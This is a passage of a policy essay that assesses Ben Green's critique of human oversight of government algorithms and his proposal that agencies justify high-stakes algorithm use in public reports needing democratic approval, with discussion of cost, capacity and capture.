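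In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that is not allowed to change any sentence has no purpose. The court's reasoning is partly defensible, because it was deciding whether the score had harmed Loomis, and a score could still affect sentences in other cases. But the reasoning gives later judges little idea of how much a score may affect a sentence.

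The evidence suggests that oversight sometimes works, but an agency can't assume it will. Green goes too far in saying that overrides cannot correct an algorithm's errors, since the hotline workers in Allegheny County corrected many. His advice to improve an untrustworthy algorithm or stop using it would not have helped them, because nobody knew about the software fault at the time.

That is enough to justify Green's alternative, which has two stages. In the first, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must write a report defending it. Green would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency must consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. If the decision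 needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

The report must also contain evidence that the planned oversight works. Green suggests running cheap experiments first with members of the public, to find obvious problems, and then with the professionals who will use the tool. The agency must also plan to monitor staff after adoption, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body must approve it before the agency can use the algorithm. Green's models include Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

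Under such a scheme, the benefits department might have to state that its officers catch 80% of wrong scores. American rail regulations similarly require companies to document their assumptions about human performance in a form that they can later compare with experience. If an audit of the department then found that officers caught 30%, whoever signed the report would be the first to have to explain. Green would still hold the officers accountable, but less so if no one could reasonably have expected them to do the job.

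### Cost, capacity and capture

All of this is expensive. Crootof and colleagues take their examples of good regulation from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, and concede that such heavy rules may be harder to justify where failures are not deadly. The American guidelines on control-room displays and similar equipment in nuclear plants run to 563 pages. An office that sorts parking permit requests does not need such detailed rules, and Green limits his proposal to high-stakes decisions.

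Small deployers, such as a town that handles 300 housing applications a year, have too few cases for a useful experiment, which is a harder problem than cost. Several towns with the same software could pool their results, but Green notes that people's responses to an algorithm depend on local details. Laboratory results may not carry over to offices either. In the study of racial gaps in performance ratings, a message about accountability changed decisions in an online experiment but made no detectable difference to real managers. Monitoring after adoption is therefore at least as important as evidence beforehand.

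Forums run short of capacity too. In March 2026 the ECB (2026) announced a simpler way of supervising banks' models, to free staff for closer work on riskier ones. On the same day, the EBA revised its criteria so that far fewer changes to credit-risk models need approval. This may be a sensible use of limited staff, since a supervisor who approves hundreds of trivial changes is close to rubber-stamping, but it also means that the bank initially decides which changes are trivial. If one of the world's best-resourced financial supervisors has to limit what it reviews closely, a city council with many other items on its agenda will have to as well.

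Capture is the risk that a forum comes to serve the organisation it is supposed to judge. A council would depend on the agency's own report, and the agency might depend on figures from the vendor. Councillors may also want the savings expected from the software. A majority of voters might approve a fraud model whose mistakes fall on a minority, so democratic approval can't replace legal protection against discrimination.

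Green's criticism of human oversight could also apply to his own remedy. A council's vote might provide the same false comfort as an official's signature, and the agency could answer every later critic by saying the public had approved. As a safeguard, each approval could expire after two or three years, so that the agency has to return with its audit results. Another safeguard would be to give an outside body the money and legal power to draw its own sample of files.
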